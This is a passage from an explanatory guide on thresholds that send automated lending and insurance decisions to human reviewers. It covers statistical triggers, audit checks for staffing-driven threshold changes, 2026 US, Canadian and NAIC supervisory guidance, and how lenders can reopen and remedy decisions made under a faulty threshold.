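The triggers should catch real problems but rarely go off by chance. If the true rate of factual errors were 1%, a sample of 50 cases would contain three or more only about one time in 70. The lender expects reviewers to approve about 12 of the first 30 sampled refusals. If that expectation were right, they would approve 18 or more only about one time in 50, so a result that high means the software is probably refusing more good applicants than the lender expected.

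The record uses the same band until the backlog clears, to keep the arithmetic short. A lender that widens the band in stages as the queue shrinks would list each stage and the backlog size at which it begins.

### Signs that staffing set the threshold

An auditor reviewing a threshold change a year later may find no record of the reason for it, or a record that gives "improved efficiency" as the reason. The auditor can still use the logs to check whether the lender set the threshold to match the number of cases its staff could review. This requires the date of every threshold change, the length of the queue each day, and the review time for each case.

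| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check that separates the two |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening coincides with backlog peaks | The lender had finished testing better software | Look for test results on the released cases dated before the change |
| Reviewers receive the same number of cases every day | The firm releases files to them at a steady pace and holds the rest | Find out whether the excess cases waited or went to the software |
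| Review times fall | New tools, or simpler cases | Compare similar cases, and see how many planted errors reviewers caught before and after |
| Below-threshold testing stops | The firm completed its planned sample and found few errors | Read the last results, and find out who ended the tests |
| A temporary change is renewed | The higher volume is lasting, and recruits are in training | Look for job offers, start dates and a new estimate with each renewal |

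The dates of threshold changes can alone be strong evidence that the changes are linked to peaks in the queue. If the queue is at a peak in one week out of five, the chance that five unrelated changes would all fall in peak weeks is 1 in 3,125. The link doesn't establish the motive, since a lender may also learn about new risks in busy weeks. But a lender worried about unfamiliar applicants would normally send more of them to reviewers, so repeated changes that send fewer during surges suggest that it was short of staff.

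To check for a daily cap, the auditor can pick a day when the software flagged 230 cases and reviewers received 160, then trace the other 70. The firm had a cap if the software decided those cases that night instead of holding them in a queue for review later that week.

Internal auditors don't have to repeat the tests. The Federal Reserve describes their role as judging whether a bank's practices are rigorous and effective, without duplicating the work of its model validators.

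### What supervisors now expect

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7, the best-known US guidance on bank models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. A bank should update its threshold policy if the policy still cites SR 11-7 or the 1997 guidance.

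The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, but that exclusion probably doesn't apply to a review band based on estimated default probabilities. A bank also extends the use of its scoring model when it lets software decide cases that the software previously only scored. For such an extension, the agencies consider it sound practice to analyse the new use and its limitations and to review the existing controls.

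The guidance accepts that a bank may use a model before validating it when there is an "urgent business need", and a backlog might count as one. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The lender's expiry date restricts use, and its daily samples add monitoring.

The April guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The OCC addressed both in November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners named after the federal government's new term for AI. It bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure, so a simple agent that can move money may need stricter controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts text. Examiners may also consider whether reviewers have the information,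 authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). A reviewer with two minutes per file arguably lacks the practical ability. The framework creates no new requirements, and ordinary credit-scoring models remain under the April guidance.

In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that federal examiners were asking banks where they used AI in lending and how people oversaw it. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

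In Canada, *Guideline E-23* from the federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. The previous version covered only deposit-takers, but the new one also covers federally regulated insurers. Some firms asked for a narrower definition of a model, but OSFI left it "intentionally broad" and expects firms to match their controls to each model's risk rating. A Canadian insurer would therefore be taking a risk by leaving its escalation thresholds out of its list of models.

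The NAIC has been developing a set of optional questions for US state insurance examiners, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool). Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026 and have used it to examine property, life and health insurers, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. The NAIC's working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at a meeting on 14–17 November.

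Under Version 7.0, examiners should consider whether reviewers can reverse a decision, whether they do so, and whether they are qualified to judge the software. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) adds that insurers may have to use measures such as override and escalation rates to show that their review works. Neither rate alone shows whether review works, so an examiner should read both alongside the change record and the below-threshold tests.

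Examiners may also leave rule-based systems and fixed formulas out of their questions, on the grounds that regulators already see them in insurers' rate filings. That reasoning doesn't apply to a rule for sending claims to a person, which isn't normally included in those filings.

### Reopening decisions made under a faulty threshold

A firm should reopen decisions if software decided cases that the law reserved for people, even if most of the outcomes were right. It should also reopen them if sampling finds more factual errors than the firm had said it would accept, or if the firm discovers that the software used wrong data. It doesn't need to reopen decisions just because the threshold change earned less than expected or some approved borrowers later defaulted, since a sensible loan can still go bad.

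The OCC's framework covers remediation after an AI system makes an error. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), banks may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person, and have someone independent verify that the remediation is complete. The OCC wrote the framework mainly for generative and agentic AI, but these steps suit a faulty threshold equally well.

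The lender first restores the old band so that no more people are affected. It then lists every case that the software decided under the narrower band. It can do this only if it kept the score, the cut-offs in force and the data used for each decision. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also mentions records that allow a bank to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions.

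The lender reviews refusals first, because those applicants may still need the money. After 24 days, it has 168 refusals that nobody has read. Reviewing them takes 126 hours, about one day's work for the whole team. With only the eight spare reviews a day that it has under the old band, the lender would need 21 working days. If the change had lasted a year of 250 working days, there would be 1,750 refusals, and reviewing them with the same spare capacity would take almost 11 months. An early expiry date therefore also makes mistakes much less work to correct.

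A firm with too many cases to reopen at once can review a random sample of each type, then start with the types that had the most errors. If the fault is specific, the firm can search for the affected files, for example by finding every file with a severance letter attached.

Reviewers should decide the reopened cases without seeing the earlier result, and applicants should be able to add new information. The lender should contact applicants itself, because people who don't know a rule was faulty have no reason to complain. If the reviewer would have approved the loan, the lender can offer it now on the original terms. An applicant who has since borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate may need compensation instead. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim with interest.

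Mistaken approvals need a different remedy. The borrower has probably spent the money, and demanding early repayment would penalize them for the lender's error. The lender can contact borrowers who seem likely to struggle and offer to lower their monthly payments before they miss one.

Someone outside the review team should then check the list against the files to confirm that every applicant on it received a new decision and that the lender sent any money it owed.
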